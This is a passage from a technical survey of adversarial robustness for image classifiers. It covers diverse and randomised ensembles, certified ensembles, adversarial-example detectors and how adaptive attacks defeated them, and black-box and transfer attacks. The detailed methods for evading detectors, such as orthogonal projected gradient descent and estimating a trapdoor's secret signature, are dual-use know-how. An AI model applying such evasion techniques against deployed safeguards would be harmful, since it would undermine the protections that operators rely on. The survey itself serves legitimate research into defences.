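*TRS* (2021) analyses this second problem. It calls a model β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs. A linear score has a constant gradient, so the formula for linear models holds at any distance. If β is 2, a gradient of length 1 can change by as much as its own length over a distance of 0.5. Two networks can therefore have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries so close together that one change to the input crosses both.

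The paper proves a lower bound on the chance that an attack on one model also fools another. The bound has roughly the form

chance of transfer ≥ C − K · √(1 − S)

where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients, and C and K depend on the models separately. More similar gradients raise the bound, and the relationship becomes tighter as the models become smoother. But the bound is very loose. If the two models are identical, the full expression comes out at zero or less, although every successful attack transfers between them. It is more useful for showing which properties matter than for predicting transfer rates.

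The paper also derives an upper bound, and concludes that smooth models with gradients at right angles to each other can guarantee low transferability. The TRS training method therefore penalises both gradient similarity and lack of smoothness. The paper reports that TRS clearly outperformed six other ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks, and *LOTOS* (2024) also ranks TRS above earlier methods. Part of the gain may come from greater smoothness, which can also make a single network more robust.

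### Low transfer and white-box attacks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, separated the networks by their weaknesses instead of their gradients. The method starts with two training images, for example a ship and a cat. It alters the ship slightly until one of network A's inner layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat. People still see a ship, but A is likely to answer "cat". Network B then trains on the altered picture with the label "ship":

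minimise the average of L_B(z, ship), where z is the image within ε of the ship that A represents most like the cat

Each network in turn trains on images altered to mislead the others. This resembles adversarial training, except that no network trains on attacks against itself. Each network can keep weaknesses that the others do not share, and the patterns behind those weaknesses also help it classify ordinary images accurately.

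DVERGE achieved its immediate aim of reducing the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members. In an ensemble of three networks at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% with ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three networks trained with the gradient alignment loss.

Yang and colleagues also attacked each ensemble as a whole, using PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. The table gives their results for ensembles of eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10.

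| Training method | Unaltered images | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 92.4% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE was much better than the other two diversity methods. But an attacker who knew the whole ensemble still fooled it on nearly 90% of images at ε = 0.03, which is close to the standard limit. With three networks, its accuracy at that limit was only 2.2%, despite the very low transfer rates.

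Linear models show how both results can hold. If three models have gradients at right angles, a change aimed at one leaves the other two scores unchanged, so nothing transfers. Yet a change only 1.73 times as long, aimed at all three, fools them all. A low transfer rate therefore shows that an attacker cannot rely on one member to defeat the rest, but not that attacking them together is difficult.

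The DVERGE figures roughly follow the formula. Three networks were 37.4% accurate at ε = 0.01. Interpolating between the published figures puts eight networks at the same accuracy at about ε = 0.016, 1.6 times the distortion. For gradients at right angles, the formula gives √(8/3), also about 1.6. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes linear models and L2 distortion, and the two ensembles were trained with different settings. Still, it suggests that DVERGE gained about as much as well-separated networks can, and that this was too little because each network was so weak.

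The true figures may be lower, because Yang and colleagues did not report any other kind of white-box attack on DVERGE, though they checked that extra PGD steps made little difference. When Tramèr and colleagues tested ADP, PGD left 7% accuracy, but a different attack reduced it to zero. PGD left a similar 9.3% at ε = 0.01 on Yang and colleagues' copy of a three-network ADP ensemble.

### Picking one network at random

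A randomised ensemble chooses one member at random for each input instead of averaging the outputs of all members. It takes hardly more computation than a single network, and the attacker cannot know which member will be used. Pinot and colleagues proposed defences of this kind, and in several experiments they appeared considerably more robust than a standard adversarially trained model.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argued that these gains were an artefact of the usual adaptive test. That test runs PGD on the ensemble's average behaviour, an approach that had defeated many other random defences.

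Two linear models with gradients at right angles illustrate the problem when the ensemble picks one of them at random. Each has a score of 1, and the attacker may make a change of length 1.2. If the attacker follows the average gradient, both scores fall by 0.85, so neither model makes a mistake and the ensemble appears perfectly robust. If the attacker targets one model, that model's score falls by 1.2 and the ensemble gives a wrong answer half the time. Averaging the two scores would withstand any change shorter than 1.41, so choosing at random loses some of the benefit of having two models.

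Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack, ARC, that works where adaptive PGD fails. They tested it with several network designs, training methods, datasets and norms, and found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than standard adversarially trained models. The earlier experiments are therefore no longer good evidence for randomised ensembles, although such an ensemble can in principle be more robust than its members if no single change to an input fools them all.

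This case also complicates the advice to average over a defence's random choices. Averaging works well when one change to the input can fool most of the random versions, as with dropout or random resizing. When the versions are few and differ sharply, the attacker may do better by targeting only some of them.

### Adversarially trained members

The best white-box results at the standard limit come from ensembles whose members are individually robust. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training gave 48.2% accuracy at ε = 0.03 with three networks, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. Almost all of this robustness must come from the adversarial training, because going from three networks to eight added only 0.7 points.

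The adversarially trained networks behaved as if the cosine between their gradients in the formula were about 0.8. They may have become alike because they had all learned to rely on the few patterns that small changes cannot disturb. Yang and colleagues did not report results for one adversarially trained network on its own, so their figures do not show how much the first three gained over one.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images but reduced robustness at large distortions. With eight networks, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 5.6 points, while accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell by 8.1 points. At ε = 0.01 the combination was slightly better on both counts. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the networks' limited capacity, since learning more of the fragile patterns leaves less room for the robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise found that many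 defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Training time matters because a defender could use the same computation for another defence. Training three networks for 200 epochs on one graphics card took 1 hour with ordinary training, 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training. For almost the same training time, adversarial training gave 48.2% accuracy at ε = 0.03, compared with 2.2% for DVERGE.

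The fairest comparison for an ensemble of eight small networks is a single network that uses as much computation as all eight. Adversarial training is known to benefit from larger networks, so the single network could be strong. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues made this comparison. The small gain from increasing the ensemble from three networks to eight suggests that an ensemble of similar members would have trouble outperforming the single network.

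### Certified ensembles

Averaging has a clearer role in certified robustness. In randomised smoothing, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies gets the most common answer, the usual certificate covers L2 changes up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so a share of 84% gives R = σ. The certified radius R therefore grows when the network classifies noisy copies of an input more consistently.

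Suppose a network's margin for the correct class averages 1 over the noisy copies and varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal curve, the margin is positive for 84% of the copies. Now average k such networks whose variations have a correlation of ρ. The average margin is still 1, but its standard deviation falls to

√( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

This is the reciprocal of the ensemble formula, with the correlation in place of the cosine. Ten networks with ρ = 0.5 reduce the standard deviation to 0.74. The correct class then wins on 91% of the copies, and the certified distance grows from σ to 1.35σ. As before, combining networks that all react to the noise in the same way has almost no benefit.

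Horváth and colleagues built certified ensembles on this reduction in variance, and another group, led by a different Yang, also trained the members to be diverse. These gains do not depend on the strength of any attack, but an ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation for every noisy copy. A single network could use the same computation to process ten times as many copies, but that would only estimate p more precisely, not raise it. The computation could also go towards a larger single network, and the formula does not determine whether that would work better than an ensemble.

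### Robust ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats diversity as an addition to adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (2025), which proposes a method where ensemble members learn from one another, divides the field by two aims, varied outputs and low transferability between members. Both are only indirect measures of how hard it is to fool enough members at once, which is what matters under a white-box attack.

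*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that diversified the members by boosting their margins but did no better than the leading earlier methods. It also describes newer methods that aim to train with less computation by using faster but weaker attacks to generate training examples. This is risky because Tramèr and colleagues had found that networks trained against a weak attack may not withstand a stronger one.

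*Two is Better than One* (2025) aims to reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble. It prunes one base network into several smaller ones by removing the connections that matter least. Ranking the connections in different ways, and using different parts of the training data, produces different sub-networks. The method then scores groups of sub-networks by how often the other members still answer correctly when one fails, and keeps the smallest group with a high score. This score has the same weakness as a transfer rate if it is computed from attacks that target one member at a time.

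Most of these ensembles depend on adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack absent from the training. An ensemble can recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered inputs. Combining adversarial training with DVERGE did this, but it reduced robustness to larger changes to the inputs.

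## Later detectors and the proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification, 2018–2026

Research on detectors continued after Carlini and Wagner defeated ten of them in 2017. Most of the newer designs measured what an attack does inside the network, and their designers reported scores as high as 99%. These scores are usually AUCs (areas under the curve), the measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel used. An AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random natural one. Guessing gives 50%, and an AUC near zero means that the detector almost always rates attacked images as less suspicious than natural ones.

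### The dimension of an image's neighbourhood

Feinman and colleagues' density test flags an image that has few close neighbours among the training images. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave an example where this test fails. A normal and an adversarial point each had 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same density, but the neighbours were arranged differently. The paper captured this difference with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

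Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ, so the rate of growth indicates the dimension. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / ( average of log( rᵢ / r_k ) )

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. Four at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because they all lie near the outer edge, as most points in a high-dimensional ball do.

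Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel and so move the image off the low-dimensional surface that natural images lie near. Its neighbours then come from several surfaces. Their detector estimates the LID at every layer of the network, using the nearest 20 or 30 images in a random batch of 100. A simple classifier, trained on examples of attacks, combines the estimates.

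Against a static Carlini–Wagner attack, the LID detector's AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. A detector combining density and dropout uncertainty scored 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini–Wagner objective. Even when the detector used only one layer, this attack failed on every MNIST image and on more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

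*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that an attacker could evade the detector without lowering the LID. The detector missed adversarial examples made with a high confidence margin, even when the attacker did not know about it. Ma and colleagues had run the attacks at their default settings and left other confidence levels to later work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different network. This is a serious gap because black-box attackers often rely on such examples.

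### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at where an image's inner-layer values f(x) lie in relation to those of each class. They computed the average μ_c for every class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share. The score is

M(x) = max over c of −( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c )

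This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures each direction in units of its usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A difference of 1 from the class average adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second. Whitening rescales principal components in the same way.

The detector computes this score at several layers, and a simple classifier learns how much weight to give each. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet, the detector's AUC was 99.9% against the fast gradient sign method, 91.6% against DeepFool and 95.8% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. When the designers trained it only on the fast gradient sign method, its AUC was still 93.9% against Carlini–Wagner but fell to 78.1% against DeepFool.

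LID scored 82.2% in the same Carlini–Wagner test, far below the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different networks and test procedures, so a high AUC in one set-up is weak evidence that a detector will do as well in another, even when the attack is static.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between features, using an attack that included the detector's score. On CIFAR-10 the detector's AUC was 0.55%, and every successful adversarial example evaded it. The full version may be somewhat harder to evade, but its score is also differentiable, so an attacker can lower it by gradient descent.

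### Adding noise and measuring the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test that needs only the network's logits. The detector adds random noise η to copies of an image and measures how each other class z gains or loses ground on the predicted class y:

shift(y, z) = average over η of [ Z(x + η)_z − Z(x + η)_y ] − [ Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y ]

Suppose an attacked picture of a 3 has a logit of 12 for the digit 8 and 9 for the digit 3. If the logits average 10.5 and 10 over noisy copies of the picture, the gap has shrunk from 3 to 0.5, a shift of 2.5. The detector flags the picture if a shift that large would be unusual for a natural 8. Roth and colleagues reported that the method could often recover the correct label too, and derived conditions under which detection is guaranteed to work.

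Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calculated from their published rates that the system would correctly label or reject at least 66% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

The test did not withstand adaptive attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes white-box attacks that exposed its flaws using PGD and a purpose-built objective. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presents another way to bypass it. *Beware the Black-Box* also cites a criticism of the test that is similar to Carlini and Wagner's warning against generalising from one attack's traces.

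### Planted trapdoors

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan and colleagues planted a weakness for attackers to find, rather than looking for traces that attacks leave. They trained the network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a secret pattern Δ, such as a few squares of 3 by 3 pixels. An attack that follows the gradient should reach this shortcut first, because it is the easiest way to change the network's answer.

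The defender records the network's average inner-layer values on images that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature φ. The detector flags an image if the angle between its own inner-layer values h(x) and the signature is small:

( h(x) · φ ) / ( ‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖ ) > τ

The designers reported an AUC of at least 97% against all earlier attacks and 76% against their strongest adaptive attack, which could change the image 6.3 times as much.

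*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) tested an early version of the defence. Carlini first ran gradient descent on a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for matching the signature. This reduced the detector's AUC to 46%. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of attack without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. His result was sensitive to the weight on the detector loss, however, as 8 worked but 5 was too small and 10 was too large.

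Carlini then improved the attack by using each step only to fool the classifier or, if the image already did so, only to evade the detector. This reduced the AUC to 2% at the original distortion limit. The attacker did not need to know the secret signature. Since ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, averaging the inner-layer values of the adversarial examples they produce gives a good estimate of the signature.

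The whole attack took Carlini two and a half hours from his first look at the code. Shan and colleagues responded by adding random choices and more layers to the detector. They acknowledged that carefully designed attacks weaken trapdoors and described their countermeasures as preliminary.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector in turn

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) turned Carlini's improvement into a general method in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They argued that a weighted sum wastes part of the permitted distortion. If the weight on the detector is too high, the image easily passes as natural but is still classified correctly, and if it is too low, the image fools the classifier by a wide margin but the detector flags it. The right weight may also change during the search, so that no fixed value works throughout.

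Their selective attack avoids the weight by working on one goal at a time. It takes a step against the classifier if the classifier is still right, and against the detector if not. However, a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other. The orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If u is the direction that best fools the classifier and v the direction that best evades the detector, a step against the classifier follows

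u − ( u·v / ‖v‖² ) · v

If u = (3, 1) and v = (−1, 0), following u would move the image 3 units in the direction that makes it easier to detect. The formula gives (0, 1), which still helps to fool the classifier and, for small steps, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken in their published form. The first was the trapdoor detector with random selection of inner-layer values. The second, dense-layer analysis, trains another network to recognise attacks from the classifier's inner layers. The third, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, compares the classifier's answer with that of a network that works on a wavelet transform of the image. The fourth, the steganalysis detector, uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the search for hidden messages in pictures.

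The table gives the share of attacks that both produced a chosen wrong label and passed the detector, when the detector wrongly flagged 5% of natural images. The new figures are for the more successful of the two attacks.

| Detector | Dataset | Designers' figure, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
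| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Even with thresholds so strict that the detectors wrongly flagged half of natural images, between 62% and 98% of the attacks still succeeded at ε = 0.031. The steganalysis result is a little less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler classifier and tested only one of its two sets of statistics. The designers of the trapdoor detector and of dense-layer analysis confirmed that the attacked images evaded detection.

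The choice of attack still mattered. Against dense-layer analysis at ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warned other researchers against applying their method blindly, since a future defence may need a different one.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. He calls a system with a detector robust on a natural image x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed image within ε of x. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that rejects everything.

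From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. An attacker has changed x by at most ε/2, and the classifier receives the result, x̂. It works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

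The search in step 2 cannot come up empty. The natural image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that point can be from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system correctly labels every point it accepts within ε of x, so its labels for x̂ in step 1 and for x′ are both correct. The new classifier is therefore correct for every change up to ε/2 on every image where the original system was robust up to ε. It is also at least as accurate on natural images.

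The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. By choosing the nearest valid message, the receiver can correct only one flipped bit.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier which is correct for every change up to ε/2 can be turned into a system that either rejects or correctly labels every change up to ε. The system rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it. If it accepts an image x̂ within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. That point has the same label as x̂ because the system accepted x̂, and the label is correct because the classifier is robust around x. The system also rejects natural images on which the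 classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Neither construction is a practical defence, because the region a neural network accepts has a complicated shape and nobody knows an efficient way to search the whole neighbourhood of an image for a point in that region. The radius also halves, so a detector could handle changes twice as large as a classifier can without contradicting the theorem. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of a sticker placed on the picture is not such a distance, so the result does not cover attacks measured that way.

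### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether published claims were plausible. He compared two hypothetical claims about defences on CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under attack at 4/255. The second is that a defence that can reject inputs achieves 90% at 8/255. An expert would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier of the time achieved about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. The second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, even though it sounds more modest.

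That exception weakens the argument only if unlimited computation would make robust classification easy. Tramèr thought this unlikely. Adversarially trained networks classify attacked CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power, and his construction uses no more data than the detector. He acknowledged that this evidence was not proof, so an implausible claim might still be a real breakthrough.

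Most papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy, so he estimated it from the figures they do report:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − ( false-positive rate + false-negative rate + error on natural images )

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distortion of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distortion of 2. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues claimed success at a distortion of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distortion, an attacker could often replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit.

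Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The table gives those that this account has already described.

| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Claimed, with rejection, at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
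| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any that existed, but none of the papers mentioned this. Earlier tests, including those in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, had refuted several of the 14 claims. Tramèr blamed these claims on a shortage of adaptive tests, since most designers had tried only fixed attacks.

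Some of the gaps are small enough that a better classifier could close them; the gap for Grosse and colleagues is only 4 points. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a detector works. The noise test by Roth and colleagues passed comfortably, but adaptive attacks defeated it. The check can help identify implausibly good claims, but plausible ones still have to be tested with a strong attack.

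### Provable detection

The option to reject does help certified defences. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a way to prove that no change of up to ε to an input will alter a network's answer. A defender can use the same proof as a detector by rejecting every input for which it fails. If an attacker changes the answer by moving a correctly classified image by at most ε, the original image is within ε of the new one and has a different label. The proof must then fail for the new image, so the system rejects every such attack. It will also reject some natural images. The paper's digit classifier had a provable error below 5.8% for L-infinity changes up to 0.1.

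Sheikholeslami and colleagues later trained a certified detector for CIFAR-10. Tramèr compared it with the best certified classifier he knew of, which came from a group led by Huan Zhang.

| L-infinity limit | Certified classifier | Certified system with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | no figure |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | no figure | 32% |

The detector had almost the same certified accuracy as a classifier without the option to reject, but against changes twice as large. The detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while the classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. This matches the factor of two in the theorem, and the detector runs efficiently, unlike Tramèr's construction. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls slowly as changes grow within this range, so tolerating changes twice as large adds little accuracy at any fixed limit. At 8/255, the option to reject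 raised certified accuracy by only 4 points.

### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

Researchers have continued to propose new signals. *GradID* (2025) also measures intrinsic dimension, but uses the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters instead of the positions of neighbouring images. It predicts a lower dimension for attacked inputs than for natural ones, whereas Ma and colleagues expected a higher one for the inputs themselves. The history of LID suggests that any such signal should be tested on high-confidence and transferred examples, and on attacks that optimise against it.

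Another line of work applies adversarial training to the detector, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender adjusts only the detector's parameters. The classifier is unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy on natural images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also leave the classifier unchanged. They train a copy of it, called the verifier, on attacked images. They design each attack to make the classifier choose a wrong class, make the verifier stop choosing the correct one, and give the image inner-layer values typical of the wrong class, which they call the class's signature. The verifier learns to recover the original label from these images while keeping its answers on natural ones.

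In use, the classifier gives an answer ŷ, and the suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the same answer:

A(x) = 1 − p_verifier( ŷ | x )

If the classifier predicts "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of natural images.

The attacker in their tests knew both networks and attacked them together. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the system accepted. The L-infinity limit was 8/255 and the L2 limit was 3. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and its images are larger than those in CIFAR-10.

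| Dataset | PGD, L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Two other L-infinity attacks, neither used to train the verifier and one starting from AutoAttack's results, gave figures within about a point of PGD's. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, accepted 97% to 100% of the adversarial examples. The verifier did much better than the alternatives in the study but still missed more than half of the L-infinity attacks.

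Almost all of the gain came from adversarial training. Without it, the share of accepted attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on natural images but made detection slightly worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left them out, the share of accepted attacks fell from 57.2% to 51.1%.

An adversarially trained classifier is the natural comparison. On CIFAR-10, the unchanged classifier labels 93% of natural images correctly, and PGD fools it on nearly all of them. If the verifier catches about 43% of those attacks, the system's robust accuracy with rejection is roughly 40%. That figure is believable by Tramèr's check, but it is lower than the 48% to 49% that Yang and colleagues measured for adversarially trained ensembles, which could not reject inputs, at almost the same perturbation limit. The verifier's tests were also easier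 for the defender, because the attacker had to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class for each image.

The verifier does better on unaltered images. Even if the classifier would have correctly labelled every unaltered image the verifier rejects, the system still labels about 87% correctly, compared with 79% for Yang and colleagues' ensemble of eight. A defender who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the verifier.

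The L2 results look worse than they are because the L2 and L-infinity limits are not equivalent. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only 1.74. An L2 limit of 3 allows much more distortion than that, and is six times the usual L2 limit for this dataset. Full-size STL-10 images have nine times as many values, so the same L-infinity change gives an L2 distortion of about 5.2. If the tests used full-size images, the L2 attacker was more tightly constrained on STL-10 than the L-infinity attacker, which may be why the verifier did better there.

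## Attackers who cannot see the model, 2017–2026

The adaptive attacks that defeated most of these defences assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, or can train close copies of it, and has unlimited attempts. Many real attackers are weaker. A spammer or fraudster usually faces a service that hides its model, charges for queries and may ban accounts, and he gives up when an attack costs more than it earns. The strongest practical case for ensembles, filters and detectors is that they may still stop or slow him even if they fail against a white-box attacker.

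### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued this case with evidence from industry. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

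However, this sample would probably have missed a successful gradient attack. An attack with a high confidence margin makes the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, so the page never reaches the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded in their slides that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on deployed systems with millions of users, does not consider the usual kind of adversarial example a significant concern there, but adds that no known defence gives guarantees against the most likely attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds that many published "real-world" attacks involved no malice or were carried out by academics. Interviews with practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), however,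 found evidence of attackers targeting deployed systems with partly automated fraud.

Real systems also differ from the classifiers in most experiments, which are tested on their own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep networks in the last layer. The final decision depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change to a message worked. Warren He and colleagues had defeated combinations of weak defences by following the gradients of all the parts at once, but a spammer who cannot see the models cannot compute those gradients.

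The usual objection to relying on secrecy is that it is easily lost. An attacker may reconstruct a model from its answers, and a leak could remove the protection without the defender noticing. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet showed that hiding the parameters gives little protection if the attacker knows the design. Hiding the design and delaying the answers may protect a system better, but researchers can hardly measure how much without access to such systems.

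### Attacks made on other models

A transfer attack is made on a substitute model and needs no queries to the target. In 2018, Tramèr and colleagues published ensemble adversarial training as a defence against transfer attacks. The defender attacks several fixed networks and trains a new network on the resulting images with their correct labels. Because the attacks come from other networks, the new network cannot weaken them during training by masking its own gradients. The defender runs only the new network after training, so the deployed defence is not itself an ensemble.

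In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made on a separate network. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, somewhat more than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Test | Ordinary network | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images | 7.8% | 14.6% |
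| Fast gradient sign, any wrong class | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, any wrong class | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, chosen wrong class | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The defence made the one-step attack almost useless, but nearly doubled the error on unaltered images. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 images the defence would prevent about 59 successful one-step attacks and cause about 6,800 additional mistakes on unaltered images. That could be worthwhile only if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

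Diverse ensembles should also work better against these attackers than against white-box ones, because methods such as DVERGE reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed training against attacks from publicly available models, giving up protection against white-box attackers to keep more accuracy on ordinary images. All of these defences depend on the attacker's substitute models resembling those the defender prepared for.

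Attackers can use ensembles too. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images. They left out each detector in turn, ran PGD on the average loss of the other six, and tested the altered images on the one left out. They measured the relative fall in that detector's AUC for telling generated images from real ones.

Attacks on a single detector transferred mainly to detectors with a similar design. At an L-infinity limit of 16/255, attacks on detectors built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, reduced the AUC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78%, but reduced the AUC of two convolutional detectors by less than 6%. A defender who combined both designs could therefore expect some protection from an attacker with only one substitute model.

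Attacking six detectors together largely removed this protection. The AUC of the detector left out of the attack fell by 55% to 98%, depending on the detector. Random noise of the same size reduced it by at most 16% at any limit tested, so the attack did much more than degrade the images.

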